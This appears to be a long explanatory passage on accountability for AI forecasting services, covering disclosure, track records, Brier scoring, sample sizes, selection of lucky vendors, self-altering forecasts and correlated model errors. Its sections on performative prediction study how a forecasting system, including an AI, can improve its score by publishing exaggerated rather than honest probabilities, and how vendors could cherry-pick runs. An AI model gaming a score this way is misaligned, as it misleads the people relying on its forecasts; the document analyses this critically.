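# Accountability for AI systems that issue public predictions in markets and policy

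## Who issues automated forecasts, and what accountability could mean

A forecasting product is an automated system whose predictions someone publishes or sells for others to act on. Weather services have run computer models since the 1950s, and central banks have long published projections from statistical models of the economy. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now put a probability on almost any future event within minutes, and the best systems do it about as well as the best people. In the summer of 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

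Investors trade on automated forecasts, and governments use them to plan. Accountability comes up because the people who lose from a misleading forecast are often not the ones who issued it. Issuers could be required to disclose their methods, report how their earlier forecasts turned out, or pay for the damage a bad forecast does. How much each measure helps depends a good deal on the kind of forecasting product.

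### Kinds of forecasting product

A robo-adviser is a service that gives investment advice or manages portfolios by algorithm, with little or no human contact. A client typically fills in a questionnaire about age, income, goals and tolerance for loss, and the software picks a mix of funds and rebalances it as prices move. The portfolio is based on forecasts of what shares and bonds will return and how far they might fall, which the client may never see. An investment firm issues these forecasts, and the person relying on them is usually an ordinary saver.

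Price models estimate the price of a single asset. The familiar ones, such as Zillow's Zestimate in the United States, estimate what a house would sell for, and a property website shows the estimate free to anyone who looks up the address. Sellers use it to set asking prices, and buyers use it to negotiate. Sometimes the company that built the model also relies on it to buy houses.

Weather services, public-health agencies and central banks run official statistical models and publish the forecasts to everyone, mostly for free. Their users range from hospital managers to bond traders. Language models have made less progress here. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, found that no language-model system in the studies it cites had beaten specialised models on the main weather and epidemic targets.

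The newest issuers of automated forecasts are forecasting agents, which are language models that use search tools and a set procedure to research a question and return a probability. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), names three start-ups that make them: FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. The worked examples in *Forecast*, a page of FutureSearch's documentation, suggest the customers the company has in mind, including a family foundation sizing a grant, a city deciding what to charge drivers, and people looking for bets on prediction markets, where traders stake money on events.

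Agents can also forecast in bulk. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent* (2026) reports that Mantic had an agent make about 100,000 forecasts. The agent predicted 2027 revenue and earnings per share for every company in the S&P 500 under 50 scenarios, once assuming each scenario happened and once assuming it didn't. No person is going to check that many forecasts one by one.

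### How a forecasting agent answers one question

In July 2026 Alexander tried FutureSearch's agent on a real question and published the result in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). Some philanthropists had started a project to end the common cold and similar infections. Whether the project would "work" was too vague to check, so Alexander asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. After two minutes the agent had started three subagents (additional copies of a model, each researching part of the question) and read 16 websites. After five minutes it returned a probability of 7% and a written rationale citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8.

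According to the rationale for the 7% forecast, several things would all have to go right. More than 200 viruses cause colds, the project's own timetable put products on the market five to seven or more years out, and few people would keep using a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. The United States also does not routinely count colds, so even a real halving would be hard to demonstrate. The forecast is therefore low partly because of poor record-keeping, and it is not the chance that the medicine works.

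Preseen's agent gave 8.8% on the same question. A human superforecaster (someone selected for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments) said 5 to 10%, depending on how the question's ambiguous wording is read. The agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't test the forecasts' accuracy, because all three could be making the same mistake and the answer won't be known until 2040.

Eight dollars was relatively expensive for an automated forecast. FutureSearch's documentation lists $0.25 to $5 and three to ten minutes per question. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable test environments for forecasting agents, reports that one frontier model cost $5.85 per forecast, or $3.90 when it kept notes between successive forecasts. Alexander estimates that a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

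Vendors' systems use those minutes differently, but the outline is fairly standard. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, describes the system of the benchmark's top-ranked entrant, Cassi AI, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The system writes sub-questions and search queries, fetches current material, and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models then each make a forecast, and another model reviews their reasoning and sets the final forecast.

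*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) includes the log of a single run in which the agent's probability estimate changes a lot. The question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas.com would display "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. The agent runs for at most ten steps. At each step, the model writes down a probability with the evidence for and against, then picks an action, such as searching or opening a page.

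The run started at a probability of 50%, which fell to 5% after a first search suggested that renamings usually fail. The agent then looked up a WorldAtlas page, noted that the order was in force and that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised the probability to 65%. It stayed at 65% through several inconclusive searches. On the last step, the agent combined earlier hints that WorldAtlas uses fixed map images that somebody has to edit by hand, and it submitted 28%.

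Murphy ran the agent five times on this question and averaged the results. Only one run noticed the key point about fixed images, and the average came out at 57%. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, so a forecast of 50% would have scored better. Averaging generally helps (accuracy rose with the number of runs in Murphy's tests), but here it diluted the forecast from the one run that had noticed the key point. The runs also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A reader who sees only the average can't tell how much the runs disagreed or what four of them missed.

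Builders often adjust a forecast once more before issuing it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a digest of eleven analyses, lists recalibration and capping among the adjustments that improve forecasts. FutureSearch keeps its yes-or-no forecasts between 3% and 97%. But its agent gave Alexander 1% on another question in July, so either the cap was added later or it doesn't apply to every way of using the service. The cap makes little difference to most users, but someone insuring against a one-in-a-thousand disaster would greatly overestimate the risk if they didn't know about the 3% floor.

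### Disclosure, track records and liability

Disclosure means telling users about a forecast's method, data and known limits, and the issuer's conflicts of interest, before they rely on it. For example, FutureSearch by default runs a final pass that reconciles each answer with patterns from thousands of its other forecasts, and customers who want independent answers must switch it off. The data may also include the market price that a trader hopes to beat. Murphy's agent receives the market's current odds in its instructions, which substantially improves its scores on market questions, and FutureSearch recommends that customers supply the odds as well.

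Conflicts of interest are easy to find among companies that make automated forecasts. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. A company that trades on its own forecasts has a stake in when it releases them and to whom. Disclosing such a stake can be simple. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) discloses working with the company Preseen in the same sentence that mentions its third place in a tournament.

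Software can disclose a fuller record of its work than a human expert could. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, built a frozen library of 15 million documents in which agents research questions about past events and leave full traces of their reasoning, so that researchers can repeat the work under the same conditions. But a trace doesn't explain everything. In Murphy's log, the forecast fell from 65% to 28% during the model's final reasoning, without a new search result. An auditor could see the change and read the reasons the model gave, but would still have to guess why those reasons hadn't affected the forecast several steps earlier.

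A track record is the complete, dated list of a forecaster's predictions, with their outcomes and scores. It must be complete and dated because anyone can look good by showing only the hits or by writing the forecast afterwards. Vendors use the phrase more loosely. Under that heading, FutureSearch's documentation cites live tournament standings, a backtest, and a paper portfolio of S&P 500 shares, which holds no real money. None of these is a list of the forecasts the service gave its paying customers. A backtest is a test on past data. Epoch AI's *BTF-3* explains that in the one FutureSearch uses, agents answer questions whose outcomes are already known and search a frozen snapshot of the internet, so that they cannot look the answers up. A backtest gives scores immediately, but later information can leak in. Murphy's audit of a different backtest flagged such information in 1.5% of the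 search results that had passed the filters.

Only results can show whether a method works, and fully disclosing a method can mislead. Murphy compared the agent's loose way of revising its probability with a version that applied Bayes' rule, the textbook formula for updating on evidence. On 80 questions, the loose method scored 70.4 and the Bayes' rule version scored 65.7 at best, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Most statisticians who read only the two descriptions would probably have chosen Bayes' rule.

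Track records are less useful for judging forecasts that compare policy options. FutureSearch's documentation forecasts how far traffic into downtown Chicago would fall under four options: 12.5% with a $9 daytime charge, 17.8% with a $15 one, and less with a peak-hours charge or none. The city can choose only one, so at least three of the forecasts can never be checked against an outcome, and neither can the comparison between them, which is what the city was paying for. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't establish skill on these conditional ones. Alexander reports that AIs did significantly worse on "if this, then what?" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. All three start-ups now sell a feature that answers such questions.

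Outcomes can also come too late to help. In 2014 the UK's Ministry of Justice launched a £3.7 billion reform of probation, which it forecast would bring £10.4 billion in economic benefit. Gilbert (2026) recounts in *How AI can transform policymaking* that reoffending data takes two years to arrive, so there was no early sign of trouble, and that ending the contracts early cost taxpayers a further £467 million. No scorecard would have caught the problem in time, but disclosing before launch that the ministry had run no pilot might have.

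Liability is a legal duty to pay for the loss a forecast caused. Only liability compensates the person who lost money, and it can reach even a vendor who has published nothing and kept no record, because a court can order the vendor to produce documents. But it compensates people only after they have suffered a loss, traced it to the forecast and, in most cases, shown that the issuer was at fault. Fault is hard to show when the forecast is a probability.

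### Wrong, careless and dishonest forecasts

If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast has not failed, because such events should happen one time in ten. Forecasters should be checked for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events a forecaster put at 70% should have occurred. Checking this requires many forecasts. With ten separate events rated at 10%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see three or more happen about 7% of the time. With a hundred such events, seeing thirty happen by luck would be almost impossible.

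Single outcomes can favour the worse forecaster. In a simulation that Thinking Machines Lab published with Mantic, an overconfident forecast outscored a calibrated one in 60% of 250 worlds, but the calibrated forecast scored clearly better on average because the overconfident one did very badly when it lost. A single event also cannot flatly refute a vendor that keeps its probabilities between 3% and 97%.

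Forecasts can be well calibrated overall but biased in the area a user cares about. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Whether a forecast was careless depends on the work behind it, not on the outcome. FutureSearch's *Forecast a Binary Question End to End* gives a 13% chance that one of four big cloud companies will announce a deployment of Intel's Crescent Island chip by the end of 2027. It starts from a base rate of zero, since Intel's two previous generations of such chips won no deals of that kind. If Oracle announces a deployment next spring, that would not show the forecast was careless. But if the earlier chips had in fact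 won a deal and a quick search would have shown it, the forecast was careless even if no cloud company ever uses the new chip. Blame is harder to assign here because the request itself supplied the base rate as background, and a forecast may repeat a customer's false premise as a finding.

A vendor is dishonest only if it knowingly misleads. It might adjust a forecast to help its own trades, run a question six times and publish only the answer that suits it, or advertise an accuracy it knows the system lacks. A dishonest forecast may still come true, so outcomes alone can't show whether a vendor was dishonest. Whoever judges that also needs the logs, the instructions and the discarded runs.

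### Personal advice and forecasts for everyone

The law distinguishes between a robo-adviser, which tells a client what to do with their savings, and a weather service, which forecasts rain for a whole country. It does so because an adviser takes on a particular client, knows their circumstances and can foresee who will suffer if the advice is careless. A publisher addresses countless strangers, and a duty to them all could bring unlimited claims and discourage speech that the law otherwise protects.

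Forecasting agents do not fit this division well. FutureSearch publishes some forecasts and makes others for individual customers alone, using their private facts. In one of its examples, buyers of a three-bedroom house near Melbourne describe the listing and their finances, and the agent estimates the chance that the seller would accept each of four possible offers, from 48% to 66%. It does not explicitly recommend an offer, but a buyer could easily infer a recommendation from the estimates.

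Private facts also make the answers look far more precise. When asked how many subscribers a business would have if it held its price, the system gave a range of 660 to 22,000 with no details about the business. With two sentences of context, it gave a range of 1,900 to 2,480. The narrower range is more useful if it's right, and the customer has much more reason to rely on it.

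## What theory says about scoring, feedback and shared errors

To judge whether a forecast deserves trust, a customer needs a way of scoring forecasts, enough forecasts to score, and some idea of whether publishing them changed what happened. A narrow range or a confident percentage isn't enough. Statisticians and economists worked out most of the theory decades before language models existed, and it sets fairly strict limits on what anyone can prove with a track record.

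### The Brier score and honest forecasts

The usual score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write the outcome as x, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast p then costs (p − x)², and the Brier score is the average cost over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × [(p₁ − x₁)² + (p₂ − x₂)² + … + (p_N − x_N)²]

A perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0, and lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every question scores exactly 0.25, which serves as the baseline. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, found that the best of eight agents scored only about 31% below that baseline.

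Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%. A forecaster who says 60% pays 0.16 when the event happens and 0.36 when it doesn't, which averages 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A forecaster who says 70% pays 0.09 or 0.49, which averages 0.25. No other number does better than 60%. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposed public benchmark for forecasting agents, give the short proof. If the true chance is q, the expected cost of saying p is

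(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term is the event's unpredictability, which the forecaster can't change. The first term is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Many natural-looking scores aren't proper. If the penalty were the plain gap between p and x, the expected penalty for a forecast on the same 60% event would be 0.6 − 0.2p, which is lowest when p is 1, so the forecaster would do best by claiming certainty. Counting correct calls has a different defect, because it treats forecasts of 51% and 99% as the same call. Trading profit isn't a proper score either, because it also depends on how much the trader stakes and when. The founder who boasted to Alexander about his Kalshi winnings may have an excellent forecasting model, but the winnings are weak evidence of it.

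The proof also assumes that the forecaster wants the best average score. If customers all choose whoever tops a leaderboard, a vendor may gain only by finishing first. It would then pick an overconfident forecast like the one in Mantic's simulation, which came out ahead more often than not despite a worse average score.

A good score requires more than calibration. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A second forecaster says 10% on half the days and 50% on the other half, and it rains at those rates. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.17. The improvement comes entirely from separating days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely, which statisticians call resolution. A vendor that advertises only its calibration may tell customers very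 little about how useful its forecasts are.

### How many forecasts a track record needs

The average penalties of the two forecasters who said 60% and 70% differ by only 0.01, much less than the difference luck makes on a single question. The 70% forecast, the worse of the two, receives a penalty 0.07 smaller than the other if the event happens and 0.13 larger if it doesn't.

If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question, the average difference over n independent questions has a standard error of 0.15/√n. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the interval around a measured gap of 0.01 excludes zero only if n is at least (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)², or about 860 questions. With that many questions, the test would detect a true gap of 0.01 only about half the time, because about half of such samples show a smaller gap.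 Detecting it 80% of the time takes ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.01)², or about 1,760 questions.

A vendor that settled seven questions a week would need almost five years to settle that many, and would surely have replaced its model several times by then. Larger gaps take far fewer questions to detect, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. A gap of 0.02 takes about 440 questions, and a gap of 0.05 takes about 70.

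The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that the standard deviation equals 2 × |p − b| × √(q(1 − q)) for forecasts p and b on an event with chance q. Forecasts 15 points apart on an even-odds question give 0.15. If every question were exactly like the 60% example, the figure would be 0.098, and about 370 or 750 questions would be enough. (Their own figure for a gap of 0.01 is 1,392 questions, because they use a one-sided test, which checks only whether the agent is better than the market.) The formula also implies that if a vendor's agent copies the market price, its score difference from the market is exactly zero on every question, so its record can look excellent and contain no information about its skill.

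Independence between questions matters even more than the standard deviation. Mantic's 100,000 company forecasts provide less information than 100,000 independent ones would, because one recession would push hundreds of those companies the same way. If questions come in groups of ten and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, each question provides less than a third as much information as an independent one. The number of questions needed is then multiplied by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, rising from 1,760 to about 6,500.

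### The best of a hundred lucky records

Suppose that 100 vendors each answer 350 independent questions, and none has any edge over the market price. Each vendor's average score differs from the market's only by luck, with a standard error of about 0.008. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the best vendor will seem to beat the market by about 0.02. A single vendor with no skill would do that well only about once in 160 tries. There is a 92% chance that at least one of the 100 will appear significantly better than the market in a two-sided test at the usual 95% level.

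This can happen without anyone lying. The 100 records could belong to 100 honest start-ups, most of which quietly close, or to 100 versions of one model inside a company that then sells the one with the best record. Customers can't tell from the sales page which of these happened.

A buyer could expose a winner that was merely lucky by learning how many attempts the vendor made or by checking the winner's forecasts on new questions. A buyer who knew there had been 100 attempts should require an edge of about 3.5 standard errors instead of 1.96. On new questions, the lucky winner's expected edge falls to zero. An honest vendor can easily provide both the number of attempts and new forecasts, and the forecasts require only that it keep forecasting in public.

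Foresight Arena uses a public blockchain to stop agents from backdating or editing their forecasts. Before the deadline, each agent submits a hash, a code that commits it to its forecasts without revealing them, and it reveals the forecasts afterward. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that such a record "cannot be falsified or selectively reported". They seem right about falsification, but selective reporting is still possible because anyone with a new cryptographic key can enter a new agent. A company could enter 100 agents and advertise only one.

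Their paper also shows how easily a reader could mistake a table of scores for a track record. Its leaderboard names real models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others, but the accompanying text explains that the numbers come from a simulation. In that simulation, three agents with real information about the true chances beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005, but none of their leads was statistically significant after 350 questions. A sample on which selection alone would produce an impressive false edge can therefore still be too small to detect a real one of this size.

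### Forecasts that change what they predict

All of this arithmetic assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. A 1956 paper on scoring by McCarthy states this assumption explicitly, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most later work makes it too. The assumption holds for rain, but it often fails for forecasts about depositors, voters and drivers, who can change their behavior in response.

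A self-altering forecast is a published forecast that changes the chance of the event it predicts. Merton's 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* made the idea famous in sociology. It starts from a remark by the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Twenty years earlier, the economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people's reactions would spoil them.

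In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and, separately, Herbert Simon's work on election polls showed that Morgenstern's worry was too strong. A public forecast is correct if it still matches the outcome after people have read it and reacted. If the chance of an event depends on the published probability in a known way, the relationship can be drawn as a curve, with the published probability along the bottom of the graph and the resulting chance up the side. The curve starts at or above the diagonal, where the two are equal, because no chance is below 0, and ends at or below it because no chance is above 1. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any meeting point is a correct forecast.

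The simplest version is a straight line:

chance of the event = a + b × forecast.

Here a is the chance if the published forecast F is zero, and b measures how strongly people react to it. Setting the chance equal to F gives F = a / (1 − b).

Suppose a bank run has a = 0.05 and b = 0.8. An analyst who thinks the risk is 5% publishes that number, some depositors get nervous, and the risk rises to 9%. If the analyst updates the forecast to 9%, the risk rises to about 12%, and so on until the forecast settles at 0.05 / 0.2 = 25%. The forecast is then right, but it is five times the risk the bank would have faced with a forecast of zero.

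Suppose a health agency forecasts the risk that hospitals will run out of beds. Its model gives a risk of 80% if nobody reacts (a = 0.8), but the public stays at home more when the forecast is worse (b = −0.6). If the agency publishes 80%, the risk drops to 32%. The self-consistent forecast is 0.8 / 1.6 = 50%.

| Case | Published forecast | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
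| Bank run | 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| Bank run | 25% (self-consistent) | 25% | 0.19 |
| Bank run | 100% | 85% | 0.15 |
| Hospital beds | 0% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Hospital beds | 50% (self-consistent) | 50% | 0.25 |
| Hospital beds | 80% | 32% | 0.45 |
| Hospital beds | 100% | 20% | 0.80 |

In the hospital case, hospitals overflow half the time under the agency with the best score. The agency that publishes 80% scores poorly but prevents more than a third of those overflows. Someone who looked only at its record would conclude that it had raised false alarms. Exaggeration isn't necessarily good policy, though, because people stop reacting to an agency that always warns, which moves b towards zero, and staying at home also does harm. The Brier score can't settle which agency's policy is better because it measures neither the damage from overflowing hospitals nor the harm from precautions.

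The bank case is worse because the score rewards false forecasts. The honest forecast of 25% scores 0.19, which is worse than the 0.05 for a false all-clear or the 0.15 for a false announcement that a run is certain. An analyst who had bet against the bank could announce that a run was certain and point to a better record than an honest rival's.

### When good scores reward influence

Machine-learning researchers now study the same problem under the name "performative prediction", which comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020). *Performative Prediction* distinguishes stable forecasts from optimal ones, which are the same when a forecast has no influence. A forecast is stable if no other forecast would score better against the outcomes that follow from publishing it, which is the self-consistent point of 1954. It is optimal if publishing a different forecast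 would not have led to a better score, taking into account how that forecast would have changed the outcomes.

Their example is a coin whose bias shifts slightly with the forecast. If the coin would land heads 60% of the time under a neutral 50% forecast, and the reaction is b = 0.2, the stable forecast is 62.5%. The forecast with the best expected score is 66.7%, although the coin then lands heads only 63.3% of the time. The forecaster gains by exaggerating slightly because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

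The gain here is tiny, about 0.001 on the Brier score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the problem is general. Under fairly mild conditions, the score-maximising forecast is almost never self-consistent, whichever strictly proper score is used. In the paper's simulations, the reported probability was often more than 5 to 10 points away from the truth. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) reached a similar result with a different model, and both papers construct alternative scores that reduce the incentive to misreport. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can bring the score-maximising forecast as close to honesty as they like if the forecaster's influence has a limit. They prove that this can't be done with three or more possible outcomes.

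There can also be several honest answers. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that publishes the chance of a bank run, where the actual chance responds to the forecast along a curve rather than a straight line. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, but the middle one is unstable. If the newspaper keeps correcting its forecast, it drifts down to 10% from a start slightly below 60%, and up to 90% from a start slightly above. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so an auditor using the score would find no fault with either forecast, even though the bank probably survives under one and probably fails under the other.

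A correct public forecast may not exist, because its existence depends on conditions that real institutions break. Suppose a government orders people to stay at home whenever the published risk reaches 50%. If the actual risk is 80% without the order and 10% with it, any published number will be wrong. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct prediction may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating cases have at least one correct forecast.

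In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) objects that to find a forecast that stays correct after people react to it, Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction curve, including how much people will believe the forecast. He divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be jammed. When there are enough hermits and people learn from their mistakes, a forecaster can be right without knowing how many people believe the forecast. Among trackers, a groundless forecast can come true because everyone trusts the forecaster.

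Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, removes much of this difficulty but also shows that doing so achieves little. He proves that a learning procedure that can choose its forecasts partly at random can produce calibrated public forecasts however people react, even when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in behavior. In the stay-at-home example, the agency could publish 49% on 57% of occasions and 51% on the rest. The average forecast and the average outcome would then both be about 50%, so a calibration table that pooled forecasts near 50% would look perfect, even though the risk was 80% after a forecast of 49% and 10% after a forecast of 51%.

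His second result is a bigger problem for track records. A forecast can pass every calibration test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. In the extreme case, the audience always makes the forecast come true (a = 0 and b = 1). A forecaster who says 50% each time is then perfectly calibrated but no more informative than a coin toss, even though forecasts of 0% or 100% would have been right every time.

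Perdomo remarks that anyone who looks at the data from such a system may take it for a great predictor with no influence. Detecting influence requires outcomes from places or periods without the forecast, which the record lacks. An agency could test its skill by keeping some forecasts sealed until afterwards, or measure b by publishing in some towns and not others. A vendor could also publish conditional forecasts, such as an 80% risk if people carry on as normal and 20% if they stay at home. Giving both numbers is more honest than giving either alone, but, as with Chicago's traffic charges, only one of the forecasts can be checked against an outcome.

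### What an average of similar forecasters is worth

Users often protect themselves by asking several forecasters and averaging. How much this helps depends on whether the forecasters make the same mistakes. Suppose that n forecasters each have errors with variance σ² (the average squared error, if they aren't biased in one direction), and that any two of them have errors with correlation r. The variance of their average is

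σ² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

The term containing n shrinks as forecasters join, but the term that is just r doesn't. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, call the r term a floor. Dividing σ² by the full expression gives the number of independent forecasters that would do as well, n / (1 + (n − 1)r). The same calculation reduced the effective sample size of the company forecasts above. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this calculation to survey statistics in the 1960s.

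With 20 forecasters and r = 0.6, the variance of the average is 0.62σ². With two independent forecasters, it would be only 0.5σ². The 20 are therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters, and adding more of the same kind would never raise that above 1.7.

| Correlation of errors | Worth of 5 forecasters | Worth of 20 | Worth of any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
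| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A panel of 20 loses about two-thirds of its value when the correlation between its members rises from zero to 0.1. The correlation between language models from different companies seems to be far higher. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured 0.77 among three older ones.

Figures like that depend on how error is defined. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 0 or 1, from the stated probability. Two ideal forecasters who both knew that an event had a 60% chance would both be 0.4 too low if it happened and 0.6 too high if it didn't. Their errors would correlate perfectly, although neither had made a mistake. Part of any correlation measured this way therefore comes from chance in the outcomes, which averaging more forecasts can't remove. A high correlation still means that a second model's forecast adds little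 accuracy, but it doesn't show that the models share a flaw.

The combined COVID-19 forecasts in the United States, which drew on many teams, are a real example of the floor. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining 28 models gave 34% less error than a simple baseline, against a theoretical 97% if the models had been unbiased and their errors independent. The 97% looks too high, because the typical size of an error shrinks with the square root of the number of models, which would give about 81% for models that each matched the baseline. The shortfall is large either way, and the paper attributes it mostly to correlation and partly to bias, which averaging can't remove if the models are biased in the same direction.

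Errors correlate because forecasters learn from the same data, read the same documents or use the same method. Wang and colleagues traced one example among their agents to the published forecasts of a film's opening weekend, all of which were too high. The agents found these forecasts in their searches and treated the few dissenters as unlikely exceptions. Averaging five runs of one agent, as Murphy did, has the same limit, because the runs can differ by chance but share a model and most of their sources.

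*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) shows that if each document has its own independent error, splitting the documents among agents gives a better average forecast than having every agent read the same few. A buyer would therefore learn more from how often a vendor's models had been wrong together than from how many models the vendor combines, which is nearly useless as a disclosure.

### When everyone adopts the better model

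The variance formula describes a user who could consult several forecasters. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, study what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. They call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farmland planted with a single crop. They prove that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is more accurate than what it replaces, and even without the familiar danger of monoculture, an unexpected shock that ruins the whole harvest.

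Their model has two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm. The evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is somewhat more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

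Three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them, can show the effect. Suppose a human evaluator is half as likely to produce a ranking for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. The evaluator then puts the best candidate first 57% of the time. For the algorithm, each wrong pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46 instead, so it puts the best candidate first 60% of the time. If both firms use their own evaluators, each can expect a hire worth 6.21. If one switches to the algorithm, the expected value of its hire rises to 6.38, so each firm has a reason to switch. Once both have switched, each can expect 6.18, which is less than before. A firm that then went back to its own evaluator alone would do worse still, with 6.14.

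The loss falls on the firm that chooses second. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list that may be wrong. If it used its own independent evaluator, and that evaluator ranked a different candidate first, that candidate would on average be better than the algorithm's runner-up. When both firms rely on the algorithm, they also underrate the same candidates, so neither catches the mistake.

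In this example the effect is small. Total value falls by less than half a percent, and both firms would be better off sharing the algorithm if it put the best candidate first more than about 61% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, some harmful algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy, but they don't prove that most algorithms are harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk, but leaves the question open for other models of monoculture.

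The result also applies to forecasting when users compete for the same thing. Two funds that follow one model can't both buy the same underpriced share before its price moves, and two companies can't both buy the same house. It doesn't apply to a rain forecast, because one person carrying an umbrella doesn't stop anyone else from carrying one. In that case, a more accurate shared model is better unless it fails in a way that harms all its users at once. Regulators who worry about monoculture should therefore first check whether a model's users compete with each other.

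### Herding, cascades and correlated errors

When many investors sell on the same morning, commentators tend to say they herded. Herding means following what others do instead of acting on one's own information. A fund manager may herd because managers lose their jobs for being wrong only when they are wrong alone, or because the others might know something.

An information cascade is the special case in which people choose one after another, and it becomes reasonable for each to ignore what they privately know. Suppose each investor has a private hint about a share that is right two times in three. The first two investors buy, which reveals that both had hints to buy. The third has a hint not to buy, but the first two hints outweigh it, so the third buys too. The fourth learns nothing from the third's purchase, so the fourth and everyone afterwards are in the same position. If investors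 follow their own hint whenever the evidence is tied, one crowd in five ends up stuck on the wrong choice. A hundred investors who pooled their hints and followed the majority would almost never be wrong.

Errors can be correlated even when nobody copies anyone else. Two investors who don't know each other may ask different models about the same share, get the same wrong answer and sell at almost the same time. Ross and colleagues draw a related distinction from research on financial crises, between contagion, in which trouble at one institution spreads to others through the links between them, and common exposure, in which one shock hits many institutions at once. They compare traders who use similar language models to institutions with common exposure.

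Cascades and correlated errors may produce trades that look identical in the data, but the remedies differ. Everyone in a cascade is relying on the hints of the first few people, so one convincing public fact can reverse it. Having people commit to a forecast before they see anyone else's prevents a cascade altogether. Neither measure does much about correlated errors, because sealed forecasts from 20 similar models will still agree, and a new public fact may mislead all of them together. Using different data or methods helps, as does including a human who disagrees.

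Copying and reliance on shared sources can also reinforce each other. The agents that overestimated the film's opening weekend didn't copy one another, but they all read the same consensus, and some of the people behind that consensus may well have been herding. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to check whether the errors spread gradually or appeared at once, and whether the forecasters still agree when they can't see each other's work.

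Correlated errors complicate accountability because each vendor may have done careful work and kept an accurate record. No vendor can disclose its correlation with competitors from its own forecasts alone, so someone has to collect several vendors' forecasts on the same questions before anyone knows the answers.

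## Forecasting tournaments and the records that vendors publish

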